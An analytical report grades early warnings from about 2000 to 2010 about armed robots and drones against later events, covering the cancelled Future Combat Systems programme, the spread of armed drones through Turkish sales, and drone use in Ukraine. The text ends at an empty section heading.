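# Early warnings about armed robots and drones, graded against what happened

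## What was warned of, and how the warnings are graded here

Between about 2000 and 2010, the United States and a few other countries sent growing numbers of uncrewed machines to war, some of them armed. A small group of roboticists, philosophers and defence analysts warned that armed drones and robots would spread to many states and to terrorists. They also warned that armies would hand the decision to kill to software that could not tell a soldier from a child, and that nobody could fairly be blamed for what it did. Governments, they argued, would go to war more readily if they put none of their own soldiers at risk. Most of these claims were predictions, and enough time has now passed to check them.

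The best-known machine of the period was the Predator, an American surveillance drone that later carried two Hellfire missiles. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow noted that its missile launches drew much publicity during the invasion of Afghanistan, which began in October 2001. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), dates the first Predator strike to Yemen in 2002, but the Afghan launches came earlier. By his figures, the Predator had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007 and passed a million in 2010, with crews based at an air base in Nevada. A larger drone, the Reaper, joined it in October 2007 and could carry up to fourteen missiles.

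The number of ground robots in Iraq also rose steeply. Peter W. Singer, then a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Military robots and the laws of war* (2009) that the invasion force of 2003 had none, and that there were 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 at the end of 2005 and about 12,000 at the end of 2008. Other counts were lower, and Sharkey later gave a range of 6,000 to 12,000. Most of these robots disposed of bombs or searched places too dangerous for soldiers. The first three purpose-built armed robots, of a model called SWORDS, went to Iraq in 2007.

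### Who spoke

Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, took the warning to newspapers as well as journals. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, he wrote that autonomous robot weapons would probably arrive "piecemeal" and with little notice, and he asked for international legislation "before it is too late". Sparrow, at Monash University, focused more narrowly on who could be held responsible for a war crime that a machine committed. He also predicted that faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to let weapons choose their own targets.

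Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, had worked on disarmament research for 25 years by 2010. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, came to military robots from the history of computing and a documentary film about robots and emotion. In 2009 they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sharkey and Sparrow. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann (2010) listed the four founders' fears, including civilian deaths, a greater readiness to go to war, use by terrorists, and the weakening of existing arms treaties.

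Singer was more a chronicler than a campaigner. In *Wired for War*, Singer (2009) expected historians to see the period as the start of the greatest revolution in warfare since the atomic bomb, "maybe even bigger". But he also wrote in the same article that fighting machines would not replace humans "any time soon".

In contrast to Sharkey, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, forecast that robots would in time obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. But in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he called his first steps "very preliminary" and thought it too early to tell whether the venture would succeed.

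Sceptics and planners also made forecasts, which should be graded the same way as the warnings. Dennis Gormley, a specialist in missile systems, made one of the firmest in Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* (2008). He granted that terrorists might convert a kit aeroplane into a flying bomb, but he expected the job to take years of difficult work and judged it "beyond the capacity of any terrorist group". Congress and the Pentagon had set target dates for robot forces.

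### Levels of human control

Much of the dispute is about whether a person or a machine picks the target. The operator of a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator watches a video feed, chooses the target and fires. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that often carries an explosive, also steers by live video and chooses the target.

Terminal guidance, one step up, is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a human has already chosen. With it, the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link in the final seconds.

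The autonomous weapon, at the top, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Military writers use three phrases for the human's role. A human "in the loop" makes each decision to fire, a human "on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it, and a machine with the human "out of the loop" acts alone. Sharkey found the phrase "on the loop" in a 2009 plan in which the US Air Force expected people to move from "in" to "on" because drones would react in a tiny fraction of a second. The boundary between the two was already unclear, since by Sharkey's account some drone operators only had to decide, in a very short time, whether to veto a strike.

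Loitering munitions can fall on different rungs of this ladder. A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, which either an operator or the weapon's own sensors may choose. Sparrow described an American design, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, whose sensors would choose the target. It was meant to search an area of 33 square miles with laser radar, identify armour or missile launchers, and pick one of three warhead settings. A similar airframe controlled by an operator with a video screen is, in terms of human control, a remotely piloted drone. The number of loitering munitions in a war is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of autonomous weapons.

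The warnings are hard to grade partly because "autonomous" can describe very different machines. Sparrow's list of autonomous systems already in service includes cruise missiles and torpedoes, which he thought raised no new ethical questions. His argument concerned later machines that would act on something like reasons of their own. Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, pointed to two defensive systems, Phalanx and Patriot, that could already make lethal decisions in limited ways. On a loose definition, autonomous weapons existed before anyone forecast them, so a forecast is worth grading only if it specifies which decision the machine takes over and against what sort of target.

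### From a claim to a grade

This report grades each claim from its original text, because later summaries tend to make it more definite. It then divides the claim into five parts: direction, mechanism, timing, scale and actor. Asaro's forecast that the next decade would bring the "proliferation of these technologies to regional conflicts and non-government entities" is a useful example because he gave both a reason and a date.

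| Part | Question | In Asaro's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did events move the way the forecaster expected? | Armed drones reach new users |
| Mechanism | Did they move for the reason given? | A drone is in essence a remote-controlled aeroplane, which many organisations can obtain and arm |
| Timing | Did it happen when the forecaster expected? | "The next decade", so by about 2020 |
| Scale | Did it reach the expected size? | No figure |
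| Actor | Who did it, and with what kind of system? | Parties to regional wars and armed groups, with remotely piloted drones |

Before looking at the evidence, we must next decide what would count as true for each part. For the actor in Asaro's forecast, a documented attack by an armed group with a weapon-carrying drone would count, but a police report of a foiled plan would not. Each part then gets one of four grades as of December 2026. "Borne out" means the evidence matches the claim, and "partly borne out" means it matches in some cases or to a lesser degree. "Not borne out" means the claim's date passed without it coming true, or the evidence contradicts it. "Not gradable" covers parts where the forecaster committed to nothing testable (as with scale in the table), the evidence is missing, or the time has not run out.

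The grades here cover only the factual forecast in each warning. A warning is a public claim that a technology will cause harm unless somebody acts, so it nearly always carries a moral conclusion too. Sparrow, for example, made a forecast about the pressures on armies and also concluded that it would be unethical to go to war with weapons controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and no event of the past two decades settles the moral question.

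Most of this procedure has a precedent in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, most of them from the 1990s and one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far the statements had come true, giving partial credit to forecasts that were right in some respects. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and electronic warfare scored much higher (0.87) than those about weapons, protection and vehicles (0.65). Three of the five sources predicted that swarms of loitering munitions would be able to destroy numerous ground targets, so the idea was in print well before the warnings of 2007 to 2010.

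*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeated the figure of 0.76 for the NATO Defense College. The figure depends heavily on the criteria for success. A forecast technology passed if any advanced country had a fully tested prototype, a company offered it for sale, or an army used it experimentally. This standard suits a research manager who wants to know what engineers will be able to build, but it is too lenient for a warning, because a prototype can exist without harming anyone. Grading a forecast of harm as correct requires evidence that the technology was used and, if the forecaster claimed large numbers, evidence of those numbers.

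Stricter grading rules can produce very different results. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and three co-authors (2013) passed a forecast only if the event fell within 30 per cent of the predicted interval, which gives a 20-year forecast six years of leeway either way. Of the forecasts that looked eleven or more years ahead, 14 per cent passed. The two studies covered different forecasts, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the rules, though some of it very likely does. Fye's team also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, which is a good reason to grade direction and timing separately.

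Each warning is also compared with what a reader in 2008 could have predicted by extending the trends of the time, so that forecasters get no credit for the obvious. American forces had gone into Iraq with a handful of drones in the air, by Singer's account, and the US inventory stood at more than 5,300 by January 2009. A forecast of more drones earned little credit after that. The baseline depends on how a trend is extended. Ground robots in Iraq rose from 2,400 to about 12,000 in the three years to the end of 2008. Adding the same number every year would give more than 34,000 by the end of 2015, while continuing the same percentage growth would give more than 500,000. The fair baseline is a modest forecast of more machines of the kinds already in service, mostly American, with human operators choosing the targets. A forecaster beats it by being right about something those trends did not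 include, such as a new kind of user.

### Confidence, and why the warnings get no score

Someone who is right six times in ten may be a good forecaster or a poor one, depending on how sure they sounded. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's confidence and how often the forecasts come true. Of all the claims a well-calibrated person makes at 90 per cent, about nine in ten happen. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, and average over all N claims:

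Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims at 90 per cent and six come true. Each of the six adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the forecaster had made the same claims at 60 per cent, the score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, which is better than the forecaster's 0.33 at 90 per cent, even though most of the forecaster's claims came true. Of that 0.33, 0.09 is the square of the gap between the 90 per cent claimed and the 60 per cent achieved, and the other 0.24 comes from not knowing which six claims would come true.

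The formula requires a number for p, but the warnings about armed robots were given in words, and readers assign very different numbers to the same words. Participants in a Good Judgment workshop gave figures from 15 to 75 per cent for "a fair chance", according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for "likely". If an event called likely then happens, the forecaster scores 0.49 if the reader took the word to mean 0.3, and 0.04 if the reader took it to mean 0.8.

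Lehner and colleagues found a way to grade vague political forecasts. They had several readers infer a probability for each event from the document, averaged the answers, and asked other people, who had not seen the forecasts, whether the events had happened. Across 14 documents, the inferred probabilities averaged 0.74 for events that occurred and 0.52 for those that did not, so the vague prose carried some information. The method is poorly suited to old warnings about drones. It leaves out conditional forecasts, and many of the warnings were conditional. It also works best with readers who do not know what happened, and few people in 2026 could read a 2008 article on armed robots without thinking of Ukraine.

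So calibration here means, more roughly, how well the strength of the wording matches the outcome. "Soon" has a short reading, within five years of the claim, and a long one, by December 2026. If the forecaster gave a range, its two ends replace these deadlines. Altmann's "one or two decades", from 2010, therefore ran out in 2020 on the short reading and runs out in 2030 on the long one. Strictly speaking, a claim that something "may" happen can never be false. Kott and Perconti rewrote such claims as flat assertions, and the grades here follow the same rule. Calibration still takes the hedge into account, because a flat prediction that fails is a worse mistake than a tentative one that fails.

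### Traps in judging old forecasts

Hindsight bias is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs divide it into three levels: misremembering what one predicted, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one personally could have foreseen it. Lehner and colleagues expected forecasters to misremember vague predictions in this way, recalling "fair chance" as a high probability if the event occurred and a low one if it did not. Checking the printed words corrects that error. The belief that the event had to happen is harder to correct. Roese and Vohs report that considering other causal explanations for an outcome reduces the bias, which is partly why this report grades mechanism separately from direction.

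The strength of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment. One succeeded, in 2021, and two failed, the latest in 2025. The precautions against the bias take little effort, whether it is strong or weak.

Selection bias is probably the bigger danger. People remember the forecasts that came true and the ones that failed absurdly, and Kott and Perconti recommend pooling many forecasters so that one unusually prescient author does not set the standard. The people listed above are still all prominent, so their success rate cannot be taken as the rate for warnings in general. Counting their claims also misses the weapons that none of them foresaw, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledge in their own study.

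Selection can also happen within one author's work. In August 2007 Sharkey wrote in *The Guardian* that "we may soon see a robot arms race", in the extract that survives as The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007). In the winter 2008 newsletter this had become "we are beginning to see". In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, Sharkey (2008) wrote only that the military "might" let machines make lethal decisions in the "near- to mid-term future". A grader could make him look prophetic or rash by choosing which version to quote, so it is fair to record both when they differ this much.

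Conditional warnings are graded in two steps. Altmann expected a marked increase in civilian casualties if armies introduced autonomous attack within one or two decades. The first step is to check whether armies did so, and on what scale, and the second is to check whether civilian casualties rose markedly as a result. If armies did not introduce autonomous attack, the claim about casualties cannot be graded, however plausible it looks. Altmann also forecast that artificial intelligence would not reach the level of human reasoning in that time. This forecast had no condition, so it can be graded on its own.

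A forecast can also turn out false because people heeded the warning. If governments had banned autonomous weapons in 2010 and kept to the ban, Sharkey's forecast would have been wrong. It would still be graded "not borne out", because the grades record what happened. Crediting a warning with prevention requires separate evidence, such as a treaty, a cancelled programme or an official who cites the warning as a reason, because otherwise anyone whose forecast failed could claim to have averted the harm.

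## The forecast of robot armies by 2012 and 2015

Few warnings from the 2000s included a date, but two dates recurred: 2012 for an American "robot army", and 2015 for a ground force in which one in three combat vehicles would have no crew. Both dates came from plans made in Washington, so this section grades the plans before the warnings that relied on them.

### Where the dates came from

On 10 May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced that it had directed the Pentagon to "aggressively develop and field" uncrewed combat systems. The goal was for a third of the country's deep-strike aircraft, which are meant to get through enemy air defences early in a war, to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of its ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The committee added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

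The U.S. Congress put both targets into section 220 of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2001, with deadlines of 2010 and 2015. The section called them "a goal of the Armed Forces" and reserved $100 million for demonstrations by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The goal was for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", although the definition of a qualifying machine also included autonomous ones. The Army had to be able to recover and reuse a machine for it to qualify, which would exclude most of the expendable drones now flying in Ukraine.

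The most important definition was that of "operational ground combat vehicles", which meant only those the Army would buy through a single programme, Future Combat Systems. The tanks it already had did not count, so Congress was asking for a third of a fleet that did not yet exist. Congress also told the Army to explain how it would move from its planned purchases to a strategy "capable of meeting the goal", which suggests that the Army's own plan fell short.

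Future Combat Systems grew out of a plan that General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, introduced in October 1999. He wanted brigades light enough to deploy in four days. The first unit with the new equipment was due in 2011 and the whole force only in 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service, in *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009). The programme included drones and ground robots, but also eight kinds of crewed tracked vehicle to replace the Army's main tank, infantry carrier and mobile artillery.

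The press called this mixed force a "robot army". Sparrow opened his 2007 paper by claiming that the project aimed to manufacture such an army, "to be ready for deployment by 2012", and in his notes he traced the phrase to a March 2002 article in *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper. He thought the description fair because many of the components, "perhaps all", were supposed to be able to run without a crew. But 2012 was close to the date for the first unit, not the whole army.

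Sharkey wrote in his winter 2008 newsletter article that Congress "want one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015". He cited section 220 but left out its definition of the fleet. He also described Future Combat Systems as a $230 billion project to develop uncrewed vehicles, without mentioning that it included crewed ones.

Sparrow relied on these plans less than Sharkey did. His argument about responsibility does not depend on any date, and he reported that the programme's manager had insisted in a 2002 email that a human would approve any decision to fire. Sharkey offered the 2015 goal as evidence of a path towards robots that "decide who, where and when to kill". It was weak evidence for this, because the goal was for remotely controlled machines.

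### The end of Future Combat Systems

On 6 April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that he wanted to cancel the crewed vehicles. He said that there were significant unanswered questions about their design, and that it did not reflect what the Army had learned from close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected that the programme had no place for the mine-resistant trucks that had worked well there. On 23 June Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, signed the memorandum that ended the whole programme.

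By then the Army had spent about $14 billion on it, according to *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016). Estimates of what the finished programme would have cost ranged from $160 billion to $230 billion. Gordon (2012), in a history for the RAND Corporation, called it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* summarises official reviews and a RAND post-mortem, which found that the technology had lagged far behind schedule. In 2003 the Army declared that the programme had passed a major milestone, although some people thought several of the technologies needed another ten years.

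Gates objected to the crewed vehicles, and the plans still included the robots. That summer the trade journalist Keller reported that the Army would put more emphasis on ground robots and drones in what was left of the programme. The new plan was to supply the remaining equipment to all 73 combat brigades by 2025. But ground robots were to get only $126 million, or about 4 per cent, of the $2.98 billion that the administration requested for the programme in fiscal 2010. The Congressional Research Service asked whether a fifteen-year plan could be expected to last, given how earlier long programmes had ended.

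The largest of the robots, the MULE, lasted two more years. Lockheed Martin was developing versions of this 2.5-ton vehicle to carry supplies, clear mines and attack. In 2007 a prototype climbed a 30-inch step and crossed a 70-inch gap without human help. The programme ended in 2011, and Holland Michel and Gettinger give no reason in their survey. A small tracked robot with four cameras and a gripping arm was one of the few parts of Future Combat Systems to reach the troops, who used it in Afghanistan. The Marines ordered 75 of them in 2015 for $9.8 million.

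SWORDS, the armed robot that went to Iraq in 2007, was a separate and much cheaper project. A bomb disposal team had asked for an armed machine to clear enemy positions, so engineers mounted machine guns on bomb disposal robots, for $240,000 each. The three in Iraq stayed until 2009 and helped guard bases from fixed positions, which they never left. An Army colonel involved in the project described reliability problems and said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot". The manufacturer's parent company built a larger successor, which had not been deployed by 2016.

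In the news agency AFP's *Automated killer robots 'threat to humanity'* (February 2008), Sharkey said that these same three robots had proved so successful that 80 more were on order. He may well have been right about the order, but it was poor evidence of success. AFP put the number of American ground robots in Iraq at more than 4,000, so fewer than one in a thousand were armed.

### Thirty systems, seven years later

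Holland Michel and Gettinger's survey is the closest thing to an audit of what people hoped for in this period. The two ran a centre for the study of drones at Bard College in New York State and taught an undergraduate seminar there in spring 2016. For the final assignment, each student traced what had become of two systems or technologies from Singer's *Wired for War*. Of the 30 systems in the survey, 13 were active or deployed, 3 were still in development, and 14 were cancelled or inactive.

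Their list of systems also allows a separate count for the ground:

| Status in 2016 | Ground | Air and space | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or deployed | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| In development | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cancelled or inactive | 6 | 8 | 14 |

(The totals only add up if the X-47, an experimental combat aircraft that the survey lists as "replaced", counts as in development.)

Ground systems did about as well as aircraft on this count, but the survivors were not the kind of machines that would make up a robot army. Four of the five were small robots for bomb disposal and scouting. The fifth, C-RAM, is an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. SWORDS and the MULE were gone, as was Crusher, a five-metre test vehicle that could carry a heavy machine gun. BigDog, a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' loads, lasted until December 2015, when the Marines dropped it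 because it was too loud.

The labels describe military programmes, as Holland Michel and Gettinger point out, and a machine can outlive its programme or lead to a better one, so 14 out of 30 is not a failure rate. Crusher counts as inactive because its tests finished on schedule in 2008. The Hunter, a surveillance drone, is among the 14 because the Army retired it in 2015, after nearly 20 years and nearly 100,000 flight hours. The count also gives a wall-climbing laboratory robot the same weight as the Predator, and it includes no comparison with crewed weapons, which governments also cancel often. Singer described many of these systems without promising that armies would adopt them.

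The survey is more useful for showing what the 2009 list left out. Holland Michel and Gettinger added six newer systems to reflect changes since the book, including a Chinese armed drone for export and two undersea vehicles. Their list of 36 still included 31 American systems and none of the small consumer drones that would soon matter most.

### Singer's own verdict

The survey's second chapter is an interview from May 2016 in which Singer looks back at his book. His biggest surprise was the scale of the covert American drone campaign. The CIA had carried out fewer than 50 strikes in Pakistan when he was writing, and he said he would not have expected more than 500. Singer, who had coordinated a defence policy team for Barack Obama's campaign, said no insiders had expected it either. The sensors and weapons had improved roughly as he expected. He found the growth of autonomy more striking,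 mainly because it let people with little training use the machines.

He also gave figures that count against the idea of a robot army. None of the Pentagon's ten largest programmes was for an uncrewed system. The American military had a little over 10,000 uncrewed aircraft and 12,000 ground robots, which he presented as rapid growth over ten years. But he had earlier said there were about 12,000 ground robots in Iraq alone at the end of 2008. If both figures are roughly right, the number stopped growing once the demand for bomb disposal in Iraq fell. Even the cautious extension of the earlier trend, to more than 34,000 by the end of 2015, was almost three times too high.

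Singer said that if he were writing the book again, he would pay more attention to automation inside crewed machines. His example was the *Zumwalt*, a new destroyer with a crew of 141. A ship of its size and role had needed 1,293 a couple of generations earlier. A target such as "one third uncrewed" does not measure this kind of change, because a ship with a tenth of the crew still counts as crewed.

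### Ukraine

Ground robots did eventually take over some of the infantry's work, but in Ukraine's army, which needed them because it was running out of soldiers. Shinseki had wanted robots to make a well-manned army quicker to move. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported from Kyiv in February that Ukraine was in many cases replacing infantry with aerial drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. Front-line units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some had 30 per cent. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters held five to ten kilometres of front. Analysts put the overall shortage at about 300,000 people.

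Ground robots in Ukraine have mostly carried ammunition and food forward and wounded soldiers back, over ground where aerial drones make it very dangerous to drive or walk. A smaller number carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Both accounts come from the units themselves, which had good reason to publicise a success, and two episodes are too few to show how often machines take ground.

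It is also hard to separate the robots' contribution from that of the aircraft overhead. Livingstone describes a front held increasingly by machines and the "skeleton crews" that control them, but her figure of 12 fighters is a count of soldiers, not robots. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones made 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That share is mainly due to mass-produced aerial drones. Fedorov also called for a new "Army of Robots", which suggests he did not think Ukraine had one yet.

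### Canton's 2,000 robots

The boldest forecast of the period came from James Canton, head of the consultancy Institute for Global Futures. He predicted that within a decade armies would deploy detachments of 150 soldiers and 2,000 robots, or about 13 robots to each soldier. The forecast traces back to the AFP report of February 2008, which paraphrases him in one sentence without naming a publication, an army or a type of robot. The report omits any conditions he may have attached.

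The forecast's deadline, as reported, was February 2018. By Singer's figures, the United States had about 22,000 uncrewed machines in 2016, enough for 11 of Canton's detachments, with 1,650 soldiers in total. His ratio of machines to soldiers looks less absurd in Ukraine in 2026, where a small unit can use up a great many drones. But an FPV drone that explodes on its target is closer to ammunition than to a member of a detachment, and these drones came after his deadline.

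### Grades

The table grades the American plans, the use that Sparrow and Sharkey made of them, and Canton's forecast.

| Part | Congress and the US Army | Sparrow and Sharkey | Canton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partly borne out: small robots entered service, combat vehicles did not | Partly borne out, for the same reason | Partly borne out: more machines per soldier |
| Mechanism | Not borne out: the single large programme collapsed | Partly borne out: armies did want to spare soldiers, but scarcity drove the change in Ukraine | Not gradable |
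| Timing | Not borne out in 2010, 2012 or 2015 | Not borne out | Not borne out |
| Scale | Not borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out |
| Actor | Not borne out | Not borne out: they pointed to the US Army and its large vehicles | Not gradable |

Taken literally, the 2015 goal cannot be measured, because Future Combat Systems never supplied the combat vehicles, a third of which were supposed to be uncrewed. On the ordinary reading, that a third of the Army's combat vehicles would be uncrewed, the result was close to zero. The aircraft goal failed too. The Predator did not qualify, because the definition required an aircraft that could get through working air defences. The X-47 programme, which was meant to lead to such an aircraft, became a plan for a refuelling drone in 2016.

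Sparrow and Sharkey worded their forecasts more carefully than the table may suggest. Sparrow wrote that the Army "aims" to build its robot army and Sharkey that Congress "want" its third. Both statements were true, but they mistakenly treated an official target as evidence of what would happen. There were reasons for doubt at the time, since the Army was among those who called Future Combat Systems a high-risk venture. Arkin, who disagreed with Sharkey about where robots would lead, also cited the programme's $230 billion price. Because so many authors relied on the same programme, their agreement about the pace of change was little better as evidence than a single opinion.

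Singer also said that fighting machines would not replace humans "any time soon." He was right if "soon" meant a short period, but only partly right if it meant a longer one, because machines now do much of what infantry used to do on some stretches of the Ukrainian front.

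## The forecast that armed drones would spread to many states and armed groups

Congress never got the robot ground force it wanted, but armed drones did spread, mostly through sales by countries other than the United States. In his winter 2008 newsletter article, Sharkey blamed falling prices and easier technology for "a robot arms race that will be difficult to stop". In February 2008 he warned that robots might soon replace the suicide bomber as a standard terrorist weapon.

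### What the forecasters expected

Sharkey made the claim about terrorists at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. His university announced the speech in *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), which gives two reasons for his view. He thought the new military weapons would be "fairly easy to copy" once they were in service. He also thought making a robot weapon from hobby parts would take little skill, and he put the price of a small drone with satellite navigation at about £250. The difference matters for the grade because only the first route, copying a military drone such as the Predator, requires an aircraft industry.

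Singer (2009) expected much the same in *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, where he counted 43 other nations with military robot programmes, including Pakistan, Iran, Russia and China. He thought robotic warfare would be "open source", since a hobbyist could spend a thousand dollars to build a drone roughly equal to the Raven, a hand-thrown American surveillance drone. In a talk that DefenceTalk reproduced, he contrasted such machines with aircraft carriers and atomic bombs, which need a huge manufacturing system. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had already flown at least four drones against Israel.

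Altmann expected that once other countries broke the near-monopoly of the United States on armed drones, the weapons would proliferate, relations between potential enemies would become unstable, and terrorists might use them. According to British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), he argued at a London meeting that May that other states were likely to follow if the American programmes succeeded. He also saw weaknesses in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporters that covers drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. It left out some producers and did not limit what its members built for themselves.

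Warnings about terrorist drones predated Sharkey's. Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms control researcher, concluded in *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) that the threat existed and would grow. He conceded that a drone attack was much harder to prepare than a car bomb or a suicide bombing, and that nobody had yet reported one. But six members of the Palestinian group Hamas had died in an explosion in 2003 while working on a remote-controlled aircraft, according to AVweb's *Military Pushes Terrorism/UAV Connection*. In November 2004 Hezbollah flew a drone over the Israeli town of Nahariya, according to *Terrorists Develop Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), from Miasnikov's institute.

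In 2008 the missile specialist Gormley judged that converting a kit aeroplane was beyond any terrorist group. He had been more careful three years earlier in *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, where he called the danger a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present" and added that fast technical change could alter this assessment. He objected to the idea that anyone who can buy the parts can build the weapon. He argued that making the parts work together takes practical experience, which can't be bought.

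### How many states have armed drones

The number of countries with armed drones depends heavily on what counts as an armed drone. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army (Molloy, 2026), gives three countries in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 now. The last jump is too steep to come from purchases of large drones alone, so the 118 probably includes countries that have only small or single-use drones.

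The campaign group Drone Wars UK keeps a narrower count, of states with large reusable drones like the Reaper that can carry weapons and fly for many hours. Its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) put the number at 48 in March 2025, and 23 of those states had obtained their first such drone from Turkey. Its later list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), includes Kuwait, Croatia and Malaysia, whose drones arrived after that count, so the total has probably passed 50.

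Most of the growth came late. About 60 countries had military drones in 2010 and 95 had them by the end of the decade, according to a Bard College study reported by Business Insider. Far fewer could use them to kill; Defense Daily, citing the same study, listed ten countries that had bombed targets with drones and another 30 that had bought or were buying drones that could do so. Singer's count of 43 nations with programmes was therefore a poor guide to how many would soon have armed drones, but a reasonable one to how many would have them fifteen years later.

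The main seller was Turkey, which neither Sharkey nor Singer had listed. Sharkey's announcement mentioned Canada, South Korea, South Africa, Singapore, Israel, China, Russia and India. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. In 2022 six countries acquired their first military drones, and all six bought the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish aircraft that is smaller and cheaper than the Reaper.

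These sales support Altmann's point about export controls. According to CNAS, the United States left room for Chinese and Turkish competitors by keeping to the missile agreement. Altmann's expectation that others would imitate American success is harder to grade. Drone Wars UK saw African governments copying the Western use of drones against insurgents, but CNAS attributes Turkey's rise as an exporter largely to quick delivery and the publicity its drones earned in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

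The change came late, as transfers to Africa show. They averaged about two a year from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023. According to a separate dataset, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026), African states have bought 1,959 drones, armed or not, since 1980, and 1,054 of those since 2020.

A state can own armed drones without being able to fight with them. Iraq received at least four Chinese CH-4s in 2015, but by 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had apparently left it with only one that worked. Jordan was unhappy with its six CH-4s and tried to sell them. Azerbaijan, by contrast, ordered Turkish TB2s in June 2020 and used them in a war that autumn, although Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors may have flown them.

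"Arms race" may also not be the right term. In the strict sense, rivals in an arms race build weapons in response to each other, but Albania and the Maldives, which bought three TB2s each, use them for patrols. The clearest race is between Russia and Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that each side takes apart the other's inventions and copies them. That race mostly took place during a war, whereas Sharkey and Altmann had worried about one that would make war more likely.

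### From the Harop to the Shahed

Loitering munitions had existed since the late 1980s, but few armies wanted them for the first thirty years. CNAS dates serious international interest from the autumn 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used them, including the Israeli-made Harop, to destroy Armenian equipment. By 2023, Israel had supplied 22 of the transfers in the dataset, Iran 17, the United States 6 and Poland 4, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. A transfer can be a handful of weapons or thousands, so these counts don't measure how many weapons each country supplied.

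The drones that Iran sold to Russia soon outnumbered all earlier armed drones. Most Shahed-type drones fly to coordinates chosen before launch, which makes them closer to slow, cheap cruise missiles than to loitering munitions. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes one-way attack drones as increasingly similar to short-range missiles, and Drone Wars UK leaves them out of its count for much the same reason.

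Russia launched about 55,000 of these drones in 2025, or about 150 a day, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). That was roughly five times as many as in 2024. The British Ministry of Defence reported more than 5,400 launches in November and about 5,100 in December. Three years earlier, Russia had sought foreign drones because it could not make enough of its own.

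### Ukraine's figures

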